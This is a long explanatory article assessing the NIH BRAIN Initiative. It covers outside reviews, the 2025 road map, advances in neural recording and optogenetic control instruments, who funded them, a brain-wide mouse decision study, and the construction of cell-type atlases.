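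Image analysis sped up partly because of microscopes with dozens of parallel beams and partly because of machine learning, which was advancing quickly for reasons that had little to do with neuroscience. The reviewers also listed brain implants that adjust their stimulation to the signals they pick up. These implants relied on technology that was "largely already in place" before BRAIN began, though the reviewers thought the programme had helped people use it better.

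The evidence on cell types is more mixed. Koroshetz and colleagues include Drop-seq, a method for profiling the genes of large numbers of single cells, among the advances BRAIN funded. But the first group set its targets before such methods were widely available, which is one reason the field beat them so easily. This progress supports the general strategy of investing in tools, since one new method transformed a whole area within a few years. It reflects less well on the planners' foresight, and it doesn't show how much later the method would have spread without BRAIN.

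The reviewers neither compared laboratories that received BRAIN money with similar ones that did not, nor traced how much each major advance depended on that money. Their review therefore can't settle how much of the progress was due to the initiative.

### Why understanding lagged, according to the reviewers

The reviewers said the question of how many neurons to record was unanswered because there was no theoretical framework to guide recording experiments. Without one, researchers can't say whether a recording of 10,000 cells is too small for their purpose or far larger than they need. Yet the theory chapter of the same report describes work that had begun to provide one, by calculating how many neurons are enough to capture the relevant activity for a task of a given complexity. This work turned the idea of dimensionality from BRAIN 2025 into a rule for planning experiments, but it seems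 that most researchers had yet to design their experiments with it.

Another explanation was that theorists and experimenters did not work together enough. BRAIN 2025 had proposed that existing projects take on theorists or statisticians for exploratory collaborations of three to six months, but NIH had not acted on this by 2019. Its large team grants brought the two groups together, and the reviewers wanted the same for single laboratories and small groups. They described funding for theory outside brain imaging as piecemeal and often available only alongside an experimental study. Support for training was also limited, with BRAIN paying for about a dozen postdoctoral fellowships a year, plus summer courses and a handful of other awards.

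Later spending figures support the complaint. In *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's impacts in systems and computational neuroscience*, a ten-year evaluation of BRAIN's grants for research on circuits, Bader, Bingham and colleagues put the total at about $1 billion from 2014 to 2023. The grant scheme for theories, models and methods received $65 million, or 7%. Even this money went partly to tools. The evaluators, all NIH staff, say they designed the scheme as a "tool building" programme, and some of its most popular products are programs for processing calcium imaging data. The 7% understates spending on theory, because NIH required quantitative methods in all its circuit grants, but nobody has separated out what those grants spent on theory.

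The study of behaviour was the other weak point. The reviewers wrote that most experiments used tasks too constrained to reveal much about how a circuit works. Laboratories also tended to invent their own tasks, which made results hard to compare. The reviewers asked for richer tasks and better ways of measuring what animals do. NIH started a dedicated programme for this in fiscal 2023, nine years after the first BRAIN grants. Behaviour had never been one of the seven goals, which may explain the delay.

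These explanations are plausible and match what critics said in 2013. But they are the opinions of experienced people, several of whom work on theory or behaviour themselves. The reviewers did not check, for example, whether projects with a theorist explained more than projects without one.

### What the reviewers advised

Their first major suggestion was to continue in the same direction, supporting both technology and the study of circuits. The second was to spend heavily on "transformative projects", on the scale of the network of laboratories then cataloguing the cells of the mouse brain. The third was to balance large teams with individual laboratories, which they called the "lifeblood" of BRAIN research.

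They offered five examples of transformative projects:

- tools to reach and control a few hundred medically relevant cell types in several species, including humans;
- a complete atlas of cell types in the human brain;
- a wiring map of the whole mouse brain, which would mean imaging about 300,000 slices;
- treatments that correct a faulty circuit behind a major symptom of brain disease;
- a study of how the brain retrieves and uses what it has stored in memory.

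The first three would produce tools or reference data, and the fourth would produce a treatment. Only the memory project starts from a question about how the brain works.

Another proposal in the report fits the gap in understanding better, though the reviewers did not include it among the transformative projects. As one of the long-term goals for theory, they suggested working towards a complete computational theory of one simple animal, such as the hydra, roundworm, fruit fly or larval zebrafish. They thought this could also show which measurements an explanation requires. The proposal would have given the programme a goal about understanding that outsiders could check, because a complete theory should predict what the animal does when an experimenter changes its circuits.

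The reviewers' proposed budget also kept technology as a priority through fiscal 2026, with spending on discovery rising until 2020. The first group had meant the emphasis to shift to discovery in the initiative's second half. The reviewers had identified a shortage of theory but still recommended only small changes. They may have judged that the tools were not ready yet, but small changes are also what one would expect from a panel that included several prominent toolmakers.

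NIH followed much of the advice. Its 2025 road map names large programmes matching the first three projects on the list, but none devoted to memory. Bader and colleagues' figures for circuit research from 2014 to 2023 add up to about $399 million for team projects and $349 million for smaller ones. When Koroshetz and colleagues announced the review in 2019, they wrote of "spectacular progress" and did not mention the unmet goals.

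### The evaluation that was due after five years

The reviewers wrote that NIH should be ready to examine the results of the programme's second phase in five years, or 2024. That review would have been the natural time to test whether explanations of the brain still lagged behind the tools for studying it. It doesn't seem to have happened, at least not through another outside panel. The Transmitter counts only two reports from groups with outside chairs in the programme's history, BRAIN 2025 and BRAIN 2.0.

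NIH has produced two partial substitutes. One is a report on BRAIN's progress that NIH wrote itself. In the fiscal 2024 budget agreement, Congress gave the agency 90 days to submit it and asked for the objectives and the expected or actual outcomes of each activity.

The evaluation by Bader and colleagues is more useful because they compared BRAIN's circuit grants with 127 ordinary NIH research grants in similar fields. To allow for differences between fields, they divided each paper's citations by the number typical for its topic and year, so a score of 1.0 is average.

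| Type of five-year grant | Median papers per grant | Median citations per grant | Median citation score per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRAIN team grant | 25 | 669 | 2.6 |
| BRAIN single-laboratory or small-group grant | 4 | 48 | 1.7 |
| Ordinary NIH grant | 9 | 191 | 1.1 |

BRAIN papers were more influential than average for their topics. The team grants appear to have performed much better than the others, but they also cost much more, at a median of $2.9 million a year against $0.6 million for the smaller BRAIN grants. They produced about six times as many papers for nearly five times the money. The smaller BRAIN grants produced fewer papers and citations than ordinary grants did, though some were still running when the count stopped in 2023.

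The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of BRAIN money. Reviewers chose the BRAIN projects in separate competitions, and the winning laboratories may have been more prominent to begin with. The ordinary grants also covered a wider range of work, including research on diseases. Citation counts don't show whether a paper contributed a useful tool or a good explanation, because scientists cite a paper when they borrow its method as well as when they accept its account of the brain. The evaluators call such counts an incomplete measure of impact.

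Nearly all the official evidence on BRAIN's results comes from people who run the programme, advise it or have received its funding. An assessment from outside NIH would be more useful than any of these reviews. An independent audit or contracted evaluation of the whole programme is hard to find, though one may exist.

### The 2025 road map

In its road map for the next ten years, NIH (2025) sets out four "innovation domains":

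- **A joined-up data system.** NIH would link its separate archives in stages, with common standards and a shared search in the first two years and AI-powered search across the whole collection by year ten.
- **Circuit therapies.** Researchers would adapt optogenetics and related methods so that doctors could treat a faulty circuit without disturbing the healthy tissue around it.
- **Human neuroscience.** NIH would connect findings in animals with studies of people, and pay for the first human tests of new and less invasive devices.
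- **NeuroAI.** This is research in which neuroscience and artificial intelligence borrow from each other. NIH would begin with small grants and data challenges, then expand whatever worked, with an emphasis on health.

In the detailed plans that accompany the road map, NIH (2025) promises to continue the tools-first plan, calling the "technology-driven and disease-agnostic approach" the cornerstone of BRAIN's success. Circuit therapies don't quite fit "disease-agnostic", but NIH intends to do only the early work and leave particular diseases to its other institutes and to companies.

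The road map adds little evidence on the first decade. It has no equivalent of the "Goals unmet" passages and doesn't return to the 2019 targets, such as the number of cells that researchers can control at once. Its own ten-year deliverables have no numbers. One is "fundamental principles of brain function" that inform both natural intelligence and AI. The theory goal was already vague in 2014, and the road map gives no criteria for judging in 2035 whether researchers have reached it.

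How NIH made the plan may explain some of this. The two earlier groups held public workshops and took comments from anyone. The road map grew out of the internal survey described earlier, in which John Ngai asked people who work for the programme to "dream big". NIH wrote the detailed plans with its programme staff, for review by its institute directors and advisory councils. Programme staff know the grants better than any visiting panel, but they are badly placed to ask whether the programme chose the wrong approach.

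Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University, told The Transmitter that the document was thoughtful and scientifically reasonable, and that he saw it as an effort to protect an important programme at an unsettled time. But he found it vague about how BRAIN would reach its goals, saying, "It doesn't give you something to argue with." He also doubted how much BRAIN could add in NeuroAI when industry was already investing so heavily.

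Joshua Sanes, whose doubts about politics and funding appear above, was more positive about the science. He expected human studies to be the most exciting area of basic neuroscience over the next decade, and was one of three outside experts who found that part of the plan among the most convincing. He described circuit therapies as the clinical follow-up to about 20 years of mapping circuits. Sanes had served on the first working group, so his view is partly a planner's view of where the original plan should lead.

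Moriel Zelikowsky, a neurobiologist at the University of Utah, was concerned that some proposals no longer fit BRAIN's new priorities. Until now, Zelikowsky said, BRAIN had been a place to use the newest tools and "ask more risky questions" that fitted nowhere else at NIH. If some of that work is now excluded, the programme may be narrowing its support for open-ended discovery in the decade when its early investment in tools was supposed to make such work possible.

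Eve Marder of Brandeis University, another member of the first group, questioned the point of a ten-year plan. Many of the researchers Marder spoke to were struggling to keep their laboratories open after grant cancellations, hiring freezes and the loss of training programmes. Marder said that looking ten years ahead "may be a waste of time and effort" when no one could know what would happen to science funding in the next year.

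## How far the recording and control instruments improved

The official reviews rely on expert judgement, but much of an instrument's performance can be measured, for example by counting the sites on a probe, the cells in a film or the images taken per second. By these measures, all three main kinds of instrument have improved a great deal since 2013, though at very different rates. BRAIN funded only some of the improvement.

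| Instrument | Around 2013 | Around 2019 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon probes | At most 64 sites on the probes most laboratories could get | 960 sites, of which 384 record at once | 1,536 sites recording at once (2026) |
| Calcium imaging in mice | Hundreds to thousands of neurons, about 10 pictures a second | About 10,000 neurons, a few pictures a second | About a million neurons, 2 pictures a second (2021) |
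| Control of chosen cells by patterned light | First experiments in living mammals | About 100 cells | Several hundred cells together (2022) |

### Silicon probes

Researchers long recorded spikes with fine metal wires, each 30 to 50 micrometres thick (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). To record more cells they had to insert more wires, which did more damage to the brain. *From Neurons to Cognition*, a 2020 review of recording methods, describes how engineers avoided this problem by printing metal contacts on thin silicon needles. These probes typically have up to 64 contacts, or recording sites, per needle. Adding more was difficult because each site needed its own connection to the outside.

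Neuropixels, a probe that went on sale in 2018, amplifies and digitises signals on the probe itself and sends them all out through a single pair of wires. Its 960 recording sites sit on a needle about as long as a mouse's brain, so one probe can pass through many regions. The Simons Foundation's *Coming Soon* (2017) reported that recordings in rodents usually captured one to tens of neurons, or 100 to 200 in the hippocampus. Matt Jones of the University of Bristol, whose laboratory tested the prototypes, told the Howard Hughes Medical Institute that the team had gone from recording a few dozen neurons at a time to more than 600.

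Each recording site picks up several nearby neurons, and each neuron's spike reaches several neighbouring sites, as Musacchio (2026) explains in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*. Spike-sorting software uses this overlap to tell neurons apart. A cell beside site 10 produces a large signal there and smaller ones at sites 9 and 11, while a cell beside site 12 produces a different pattern. The software groups spikes with similar patterns and treats each group, called a unit, as one neuron. It can wrongly merge two similar cells, or split one cell in two when the probe shifts. One check is the time between spikes. A neuron needs a brief rest after each spike, so a unit with many spikes closer together than that must contain more than one cell.

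Spike sorting is still the weakest step. *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data* (Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) states that a few hours of recording can take days to sort on one computer, and that nobody has rigorously validated the many methods in use. Validation is hard because researchers seldom know independently which neuron produced a spike.

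A probe also has more sites than it can record from at once. Only 384 of the 960 can send signals at the same time, and the experimenter chooses which. The NIH reviewers who reported a rise to nearly 1,000 electrodes in 2019 were probably counting sites. Neuropixels 2.0 has 5,120 sites on four needles but still records from 384 at a time, according to *An adaptable, reusable, and light implant for chronic Neuropixels probes*. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (2025) describes a 45-millimetre Neuropixels probe for monkeys, which has 4,416 sites and the same limit.

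For several years, then, the probes improved mostly in other ways. The 2.0 probe was smaller and could stay in place for much longer. Anna Lebedeva of University College London used it to record from some mice for more than 300 days, the Simons Foundation (2021) reported. Neuropixels Ultra, published in 2025, packs its recording sites much closer together. Its developers used it to distinguish three genetically defined types of cortical cell with about 80% accuracy. This partly meets one of the unmet needs on the 2019 list, which was to identify cell types from electrical signals.

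The number of signals recorded at once finally jumped in 2026. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication underlying flexible sensorimotor* (Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that records from 1,536 sites simultaneously. With two of these probes in each mouse, the team recorded an average of 1,139 units per session over 40 sessions. The average fell to 285 when they discarded most of the data to imitate a standard 2.0 probe. But the new probe's base is about 10 millimetres wide instead of 3.5, and the team held the mice's heads still.

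### Filming neurons with light

A two-photon microscope reduces the problem of scattered light by using infrared, which tissue scatters less than visible light, and by making the fluorescent protein glow only where the laser comes to a focus. The protein has to absorb two infrared photons almost simultaneously to glow, and photons are dense enough for that only at the focus. Any glow must therefore have come from that spot, even if it scatters on the way out. The microscope sweeps the spot across the tissue to build up a picture, so a larger area takes longer to cover.

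Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues reviewed the field in 2013 in *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*. Researchers could then film about 100,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish, which is transparent, once every 1.25 seconds. In behaving mice, they could film hundreds to thousands of neurons about ten times a second, using a small microscope that delivered light through a fibre. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues, 2019) reported filming about 10,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice.

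Light beads microscopy greatly increased the number of neurons that could be recorded at once. It splits each laser pulse into a column of about 30 spots, or beads, at different depths. The beads arrive a few billionths of a second apart, so the timing of the glow shows which depth it came from, and one sweep of the laser covers a whole block of tissue. *High-speed, cortex-wide volumetric recording of neuroactivity at cellular resolution using light beads microscopy* (Demas and colleagues, 2021) describes filming about a million neurons in mouse cortex roughly twice a second, and more than 200,000 in a smaller block about five times a second. Both blocks were only half a millimetre deep.

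Better microscopes cannot remove the limits of the indicator proteins. Calcium indicators have become much faster. The jGCaMP8 family, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2023 in *Fast and sensitive GCaMP calcium indicators for imaging neural populations*, reaches half its full brightness within about two milliseconds, but the glow still takes far longer to fade than a spike lasts. *Large-Scale Neural Recording Technologies for Investigating Circuit Dysfunction and Functional Biomarker Discovery*, a review from July 2026, concludes that these indicators cannot yet fully resolve individual spikes. It also notes that two-photon imaging favours the upper layers of the cortex, and that reaching deeper layers usually requires removing the tissue above them.

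Voltage indicators respond directly to electrical changes in a neuron, so they can show single spikes and the smaller fluctuations between them. But a spike lasts only about a millisecond, so the camera has to take hundreds of pictures a second or more, and each picture collects very little light. Abdelfattah and colleagues used Voltron, an indicator introduced in 2019, to follow dozens of neurons at once in mouse cortex for 15 minutes (*Bright and photostable chemigenetic indicators for extended in vivo voltage imaging*). That is far fewer neurons than calcium imaging can record.

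### Switching chosen cells on and off

In ordinary optogenetics, an optical fibre lights a whole brain region, and every cell there that carries the light-sensitive protein responds at once. Those cells may never all be active together naturally, so the method cannot show whether a particular pattern of activity matters.

Patterned light produces activity that is closer to natural. A spatial light modulator splits a laser beam into many bright spots, which the experimenter aims at the bodies of chosen neurons. A second laser can film calcium in the same tissue to show how other cells react. Heat seriously limits how many neurons can be stimulated at once, because each target needs its share of laser power, and too much power warms the brain and makes its cells behave abnormally. The light can also activate neighbouring cells that were not targeted, and the equipment works best near the surface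 of the brain in an animal whose head is fixed.

The 2019 reviewers' target of 10,000 independently controlled cells was due in 2020 or 2022, depending on whether one counts from the first grants or from the start of the ten-year plan. In *High-performance microbial opsins for spatially and temporally precise perturbations of large neuronal networks* (2022), Sridharan and colleagues used more sensitive proteins, which need less light per cell, to activate several hundred chosen neurons with a single pattern. They nearly doubled that number by switching rapidly between patterns. The total was several times the 100 or so cells of 2019, but far short of the hundredfold gain the reviewers had hoped for. The task was also easier than controlling each cell independently, because the cells in one pattern all switch on together.

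The reviewers proposed a tenfold gain every year, which would have been extraordinary for any technology, and it is hard to see what they based it on. Missing that target is better evidence of a poor forecast than of poor engineering.

Neuropixels Opto, a probe that appeared in 2026, is a different compromise. It has 960 electrical sensors and 28 light emitters on the same needle, according to the Allen Institute's *neuropixels opto sheds new light into deepest regions of the brain*. Researchers can stimulate cells far below the surface and record the response there. The Transmitter's *‘Perturb and record’ optogenetics probe aims precision spotlight at brain structures* describes the probe as modulating thousands of neurons. But each emitter illuminates all the light-sensitive cells near it, so an experimenter can control at most 28 places and cannot pick out single neurons.

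### What the doubling trend predicted

The seven-year doubling that BRAIN's planners had to reckon with comes from Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording, who in 2011 collected 56 studies from five decades and put the doubling time at 7.4 years, give or take 0.4. If *N*₀ is the starting number and *T* the doubling time, the time needed to reach *N* neurons is:

*t* = *T* × log₂(*N* / *N*₀)

Marblestone and colleagues give about 250 neurons as the capacity of electrode arrays in 2013. Reaching a million neurons would require a 4,000-fold increase, or about 12 doublings. At 7.4 years per doubling, the trend alone would take about 88 years to get there, until around 2101.

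The forecast for electrodes has held up well. At the old growth rate, 250 neurons would become about 845 over the thirteen years to 2026. Chang and colleagues recorded an average of 1,139 units, which implies a doubling time of about six years. Stevenson and Kording had expected recordings of about 1,000 neurons within roughly 15 years of their paper, and Musacchio judges that this has largely come true.

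Whether progress appears to have sped up depends partly on the statistical method. In *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021), Urai, Doiron and colleagues added newer recordings to the graph and concluded that the predicted 7.4-year doubling time had held. A 2021 blog post by xcorr, *accelerating progress in brain recording tech*, fitted the same electrode data with a method that gives more weight to the largest recordings and got a doubling time of 4.5 years. A curve that allowed the pace to increase gave a current doubling time of 3.6 years and projected recordings of a million neurons by 2045. Stevenson then tried slightly different models and got 4.5 to 5.6 years. Because these estimates vary so much, it is risky to attribute any modest acceleration to a particular programme.

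Imaging far exceeded the trend. Light beads microscopy recorded a million neurons in 2021, about 80 years earlier than the trend predicted. However, this comparison is unfair to electrodes because the two methods measure different things. One crude correction is to multiply the number of neurons by the number of separate readings of each neuron per second. Electrodes can time a spike to within a thousandth of a second, so they are credited with 1,000 readings per neuron per second.

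| Recording | Neurons | Readings of each per second | Total readings per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, 2013 | 250 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Zebrafish imaging, 2013 | 100,000 | 0.8 | 80,000 |
| Light beads, smaller block, 2021 | 200,000 | 5 | 1,000,000 |
| Light beads, larger block, 2021 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 2,000,000 |
| Two Quad Base probes, 2026 | 1,139 | 1,000 | 1,139,000 |

The largest film covers nearly 900 times as many neurons as the two probes, yet it yields less than twice as many readings. If a neuron fires ten times a second, five spikes fall between one picture and the next, and the film can't show their order. Researchers would still choose the film to study slow changes across the whole surface of the cortex, but would choose the probes to study how a signal passes from one region to another.

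Even this correction treats every reading as equally good. Urai and colleagues describe a case in which the choice of instrument affected the result. In one Neuropixels experiment, only about 18% of neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex responded to striped patterns. Another team showed mice a larger set of images and found responsive areas of the visual field for up to 70% of the neurons. When researchers showed mice that same set and recorded with calcium imaging, many neurons responded to none of the images. This is partly because spike sorting more easily detects cells with large or frequent spikes, so it may miss quiet neurons.

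It also matters whether researchers record the neurons at the same time. Chang and colleagues looked for pairs of neurons in different regions where the past activity of one helped predict the activity of the other. A single recording with all eight needles of their two probes revealed more such pairs than four simulated recordings with two needles each, despite the same total number of sites. Separate sessions miss any link between neurons that were never recorded simultaneously, so a dataset of 100,000 neurons from 100 sessions is not equivalent to a single recording of 100,000 neurons.

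Urai and colleagues estimated that recording every neuron in a mouse's brain was between two decades and a century away.

### Who paid for the tools

The dates support the 2019 reviewers' statement that BRAIN did not fund Neuropixels. According to the Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Neuropixels silicon probes*, HHMI, the Allen Institute and University College London formed a consortium in mid-2013, with University College London using grants from Gatsby and the Wellcome Trust. Janelia, HHMI's research campus, announced a budget of $5.5 million over 38 months, and the funders later added several million more for testing and refinement. NIH made its first BRAIN awards in 2014, according to *The NIH BRAIN Initiative* by three NIH officials (Mott, Gordon and Koroshetz, 2018).

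NIH funding therefore can't have started Neuropixels. The wider initiative may have had some influence, since HHMI and the Allen Institute were among the private partners at the White House launch a few months before the consortium formed. Any such influence would have come from the announcement rather than from federal spending.

The probe's development does support one premise of the tools-first plan, that good instruments need concentrated funding. HHMI says the probe required millions of dollars and manufacturing skills well beyond those of a university, so the funders joined forces. The money came from private funders, as it did for the GCaMP6 calcium sensors. The finished probes cost €1,200 each.

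BRAIN's contribution is clearer for later instruments. It supported Neuropixels Opto through a grant to Karel Svoboda and Josh Siegle of the Allen Institute, and it helped fund Neuropixels Ultra. The University of Washington's news release on Ultra, *probe powerfully records neural circuits during behavior*, lists other supporters, including the European Research Council and the Max Planck Society, so no one can say how much of that probe is due to BRAIN. NIH also awarded $473,610 for software support for Neuropixels users, according to NIH RePORTER's *Expanding access to open-source data acquisition software for next-generation silicon probes*.

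BRAIN grants helped pay for light beads microscopy, an optical recording method that Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory developed at Rockefeller University. The miniscope, a microscope of a few grams that a mouse carries on its head so researchers can film its neurons while it runs about, predates BRAIN. A Stanford group had built one by 2011, and a company was soon selling the design. BRAIN later helped fund an open-source version from the University of California, Los Angeles, which laboratories could build cheaply themselves.

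The doubling trend gives a rough baseline for how electrodes would have improved without BRAIN. In 2026 the Quad Base team recorded about 35% more neurons than the old rate predicted, and that excess includes the private consortium's contribution. On this evidence, BRAIN did little to raise the number of neurons that electrodes can record. There were also competing designs. By 2017 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, had developed 64-electrode probes with an engineer from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It was already implanting several in each rat and expected to record hundreds of neurons.

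However, wires were running into physical limits, and the trend might have flattened without a large investment in silicon. The trend also measures only the number of neurons, so it misses most of what BRAIN paid for in this family of tools, such as telling cell types apart or stimulating and recording with one device. It is even harder to judge how imaging would have developed without BRAIN. The xcorr post attributes the rapid growth in imaging partly to cheap light sensors, which exist because of mobile phones and telecommunications. These sensors would have helped neuroscientists whatever NIH did, but someone still had to fund the design of microscopes that used them.

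BRAIN seems to have broadened the range of instruments and made some of them easier to obtain. There is much less reason to think that, without it, neuroscientists would still be recording only a few dozen cells.

### One decision, recorded across the mouse brain

The largest published use of Neuropixels came from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of many laboratories that a group of experimenters and theorists founded in 2017 to study how the brain makes a simple decision. Abbott, Angelaki and colleagues argued in *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience* (2017) that the signals involved are probably scattered over many regions, and that no single laboratory could record them all. Results from different laboratories were also hard to combine, because each used its own task and analysis.

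The Simons Foundation and the Wellcome Trust provided the founding money, and NIH later added a BRAIN team grant. The main result was reported in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). Twelve laboratories in Europe and the United States trained 139 mice on the same task with the same equipment. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. The mouse got a drop of water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a short wait for a wrong one.

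The patch's contrast varied from full to zero. The patch appeared on one side 80% of the time for a stretch of 20 to 100 trials, and then the favoured side switched without warning. A mouse that kept track of recent trials could therefore do better than chance even when the screen was blank. The mice chose correctly on 81% of all trials and 59% of the blank ones, so they used this information, though far from perfectly.

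The teams inserted probes 699 times on a grid covering one side of the brain and reached 279 areas. At least two laboratories covered each grid position. The grid matters because researchers had usually recorded where they expected to find something.

The abstract's total of 621,733 neurons counts every unit that the sorting software produced, including many that mix the spikes of several cells. After strict quality checks, 75,708 well-isolated neurons remained, or 12%. These came from 459 sessions, an average of about 165 per session. That is fewer than the 250 neurons that Marblestone and colleagues gave for electrode arrays in 2013, although the two figures probably reflect different counting standards. The main advance was in coverage, since nobody in 2013 could have sampled so much of the brain during one task.

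In the main analysis, the researchers tested whether they could use the activity in each region to work out what the mouse had seen, chosen or received. Slow drifts in a recording can make activity seem to predict these things by accident, so the team also generated imaginary sessions by the same rules as the real ones and tested whether the neurons predicted those equally well. In a separate analysis of single neurons, they compared trials that differed in only one respect, such as trials with the same image and favoured side but different choices.

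Only 0.5% of neurons distinguished left from right images in the first tenth of a second, and even in visual cortex at most about 10% did. Signals about the image reached the visual part of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, after about 34 milliseconds, the primary visual cortex after 42, and a higher visual area after 78. A microscope that takes two pictures a second would have been too slow to capture this sequence.

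Signals about the coming choice were more common and much more widespread. In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, the activity of 4% of neurons differed depending on which way the mouse was about to turn it. Some of the strongest signals were in the hindbrain and midbrain, which are much too deep for the million-neuron film to have captured. The researchers could decode the outcome of a trial from activity in nearly every region, and the speed of the wheel from activity in 163 of the 201 regions they analysed.

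Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a few brain systems handle such a decision. This is a real gain in knowledge that older instruments could hardly have provided. But the finding concerns where signals related to the decision appear, and a region can carry such a signal without contributing to the decision. Researchers had already found that silencing some regions with strong decision signals barely affected what the animal did.

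Reward signals were similarly hard to interpret. Mice lick when they get water, and activity in many regions rose and fell about ten times a second in step with the licking, so the team could not separate the response to reward from the movement. The team also could not explain most of the activity of individual neurons, which suggests that most of the brain's activity during the task had little to do with it.

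The study therefore did not show which of these regions the mouse needs in order to decide, or what each of them adds. Recording from more neurons will not answer that by itself. Researchers will have to switch cells off in one region after another, deep in the brain and at precise moments, and see which decisions change. The instruments for controlling cells have fallen furthest behind the programme's hopes, though probes such as Neuropixels Opto now make some of these experiments possible.

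## What the cell atlases and wiring maps contain

To find out which cells an animal needs for a decision, an experimenter has to switch some of them off. That requires knowing what kinds of cell there are, how to reach each kind, and what it connects to. BRAIN has funded two sorts of reference work on these questions, cell atlases and wiring maps (connectomes). Both have grown enormously since 2013, but the number of cell types depends partly on how finely researchers chose to classify cells, and people have checked only a small part of the largest wiring map.

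### How researchers make a cell atlas

Nearly every cell in an animal carries the same genes, but each type of cell uses a different selection of them. An active gene produces RNA copies of itself, so the RNA in a cell shows which genes it is using. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, used this to survey the whole adult mouse brain. The work goes roughly as follows:

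1. The team cuts the brain into known regions and breaks each piece up into loose cells. Frozen human tissue rarely yields whole cells, so researchers take the nuclei instead.
2. A machine traps each cell in a droplet and gives all its RNA the same molecular tag, so thousands of cells can go through one sequencing run. Yao and colleagues profiled about 7 million cells.
3. Analysts throw out poor readings, such as droplets that held two cells or only debris. About 4 million cells survived.
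4. Software puts cells with similar gene activity together, then looks for smaller groups within each group. It stops when the remaining differences are too small by a standard that the analysts have set.
5. Loose cells no longer show where they came from, so the team returns to intact tissue. In a method called MERFISH, each gene's RNA lights up in some rounds of imaging and stays dark in others, and the pattern identifies the gene. Yao and colleagues measured 500 genes in 59 slices and matched each of about 4.3 million cells to the most similar group.

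These steps sort cells by their genes alone. Researchers use Patch-seq to find out whether the groups also differ in shape and electrical behaviour. They attach a fine glass pipette to a living neuron, pass current into it to see how it fires, fill it with a dye that shows its branches, and then draw out its contents to read the genes. This is slow, so such checks cover thousands of cells at most.

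### The motor cortex and what counts as a type

The programme's census began in the primary motor cortex, a region that helps control complex movement. Researchers wanted to know whether different ways of classifying neurons agree, because laboratories had mostly used each method separately. *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex* (Callaway, Dong and colleagues, 2021) brought together eleven companion studies, which differed considerably in the number of types they identified.

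| What the researchers compared | Types found in the motor cortex |
|---|---|
| RNA, mouse | 116, of which 90 are neurons |
| RNA plus the packaging and chemical marks of DNA, mouse | 56 types of neuron |
| RNA in intact tissue (MERFISH), mouse | 95, of which 81 are neurons |
| RNA, human | 127 |
| RNA, marmoset (a small monkey) | 94 |
| RNA, types that match across all three species | 45, of which 37 are neurons |

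The first three rows describe the same region in the same species. With RNA data alone, the team could distinguish at most 90 types of neuron. These merged into 56 when the team added data on the DNA and required the different kinds of data to agree. *A transcriptomic and epigenomic cell atlas of the mouse primary motor cortex*, which drew on more than 500,000 cells, describes these 56 types as highly replicable across methods.

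Some cells don't fall into separate groups. *Spatially resolved cell atlas of the mouse primary motor cortex by MERFISH* describes a large family of neurons whose gene activity changes gradually from the shallow layers of the cortex to the deep ones. Analysts can divide this gradient into a few types or dozens, and the data don't show which division is right.

Callaway and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used Patch-seq to test more than 1,300 neurons of 77 types. The broad families differed clearly in shape and firing, but within a family these properties often shifted smoothly from one type to the next, and few types were uniform. Wiring matched genetic type even less closely. Neurons of one type sent fibres to several regions, and each region received fibres from several types. The evidence is therefore much better for the broad families than for the finest divisions, which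 produce the large totals of cell types.

The census helped researchers match Betz cells to a type of mouse neuron, which would have been hard without it. Betz cells are giant neurons in the motor cortex of humans and monkeys that mice seem to lack. By comparing gene activity across species, the team matched them to a smaller kind of mouse neuron that also sends fibres to the spinal cord. It then recorded from both kinds, using human tissue that surgeons had removed while treating epilepsy. Under a long, steady current, the primate cells fired, paused, and then fired much faster. Several genes for ion channels, the pores that control a cell's voltage, were more active in the primate cells and may account for this. The recordings covered few cells (one comparison used four human and four macaque neurons), but the match between species rests on far more.

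### Whole brains, 2023 to 2026

Yao and colleagues sorted the whole mouse brain into 34 classes, which divide into 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. Of these clusters, 5,205 are neuronal. This scheme also depended on the team's choices. They built its upper levels using only genes that control other genes, because these separated the groups best, and they moved a small fraction of clusters by hand. They also added 1,687 nuclei from a separate experiment, because some midbrain and hindbrain cell types were largely missing from the main sample.

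To test the result, the team repeatedly hid a fifth of the cells and had software assign them to groups. The software typically put 98% of cells in the right subclass and 87% in the right cluster. This shows that the groups are consistent, but not that every boundary between them is real, since the groups came from the same data.

BRAIN 2025 proposed judging such a list by whether its types add up to 100% of the cells. That test is easy to pass because software can match any cell to its nearest type. The number of cells that match badly would be more informative.

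The atlas's most interesting pattern is that the upper part of the brain, which includes the cortex, has relatively few types of neuron that differ sharply from one another, while the lower part has many more types that are closely related. Only a survey of the whole brain with one method could have revealed this. Yao and colleagues describe the contrast but don't explain what it does for the animal. NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* gives the number of cells behind the mouse atlas as more than 32 million, which presumably includes companion studies.

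The first atlas of the whole human brain came out in the same year. Siletti and colleagues sampled more than 3 million nuclei from about 100 places in the brains of three donors, and found 461 clusters, which they divided into 3,313 smaller ones. The sample covered fewer than one in 20,000 of a human brain's cells, so it could easily have missed rare types, and the mouse and human teams drew the boundaries between clusters differently. The lower human count therefore doesn't show that humans have fewer cell types than mice.

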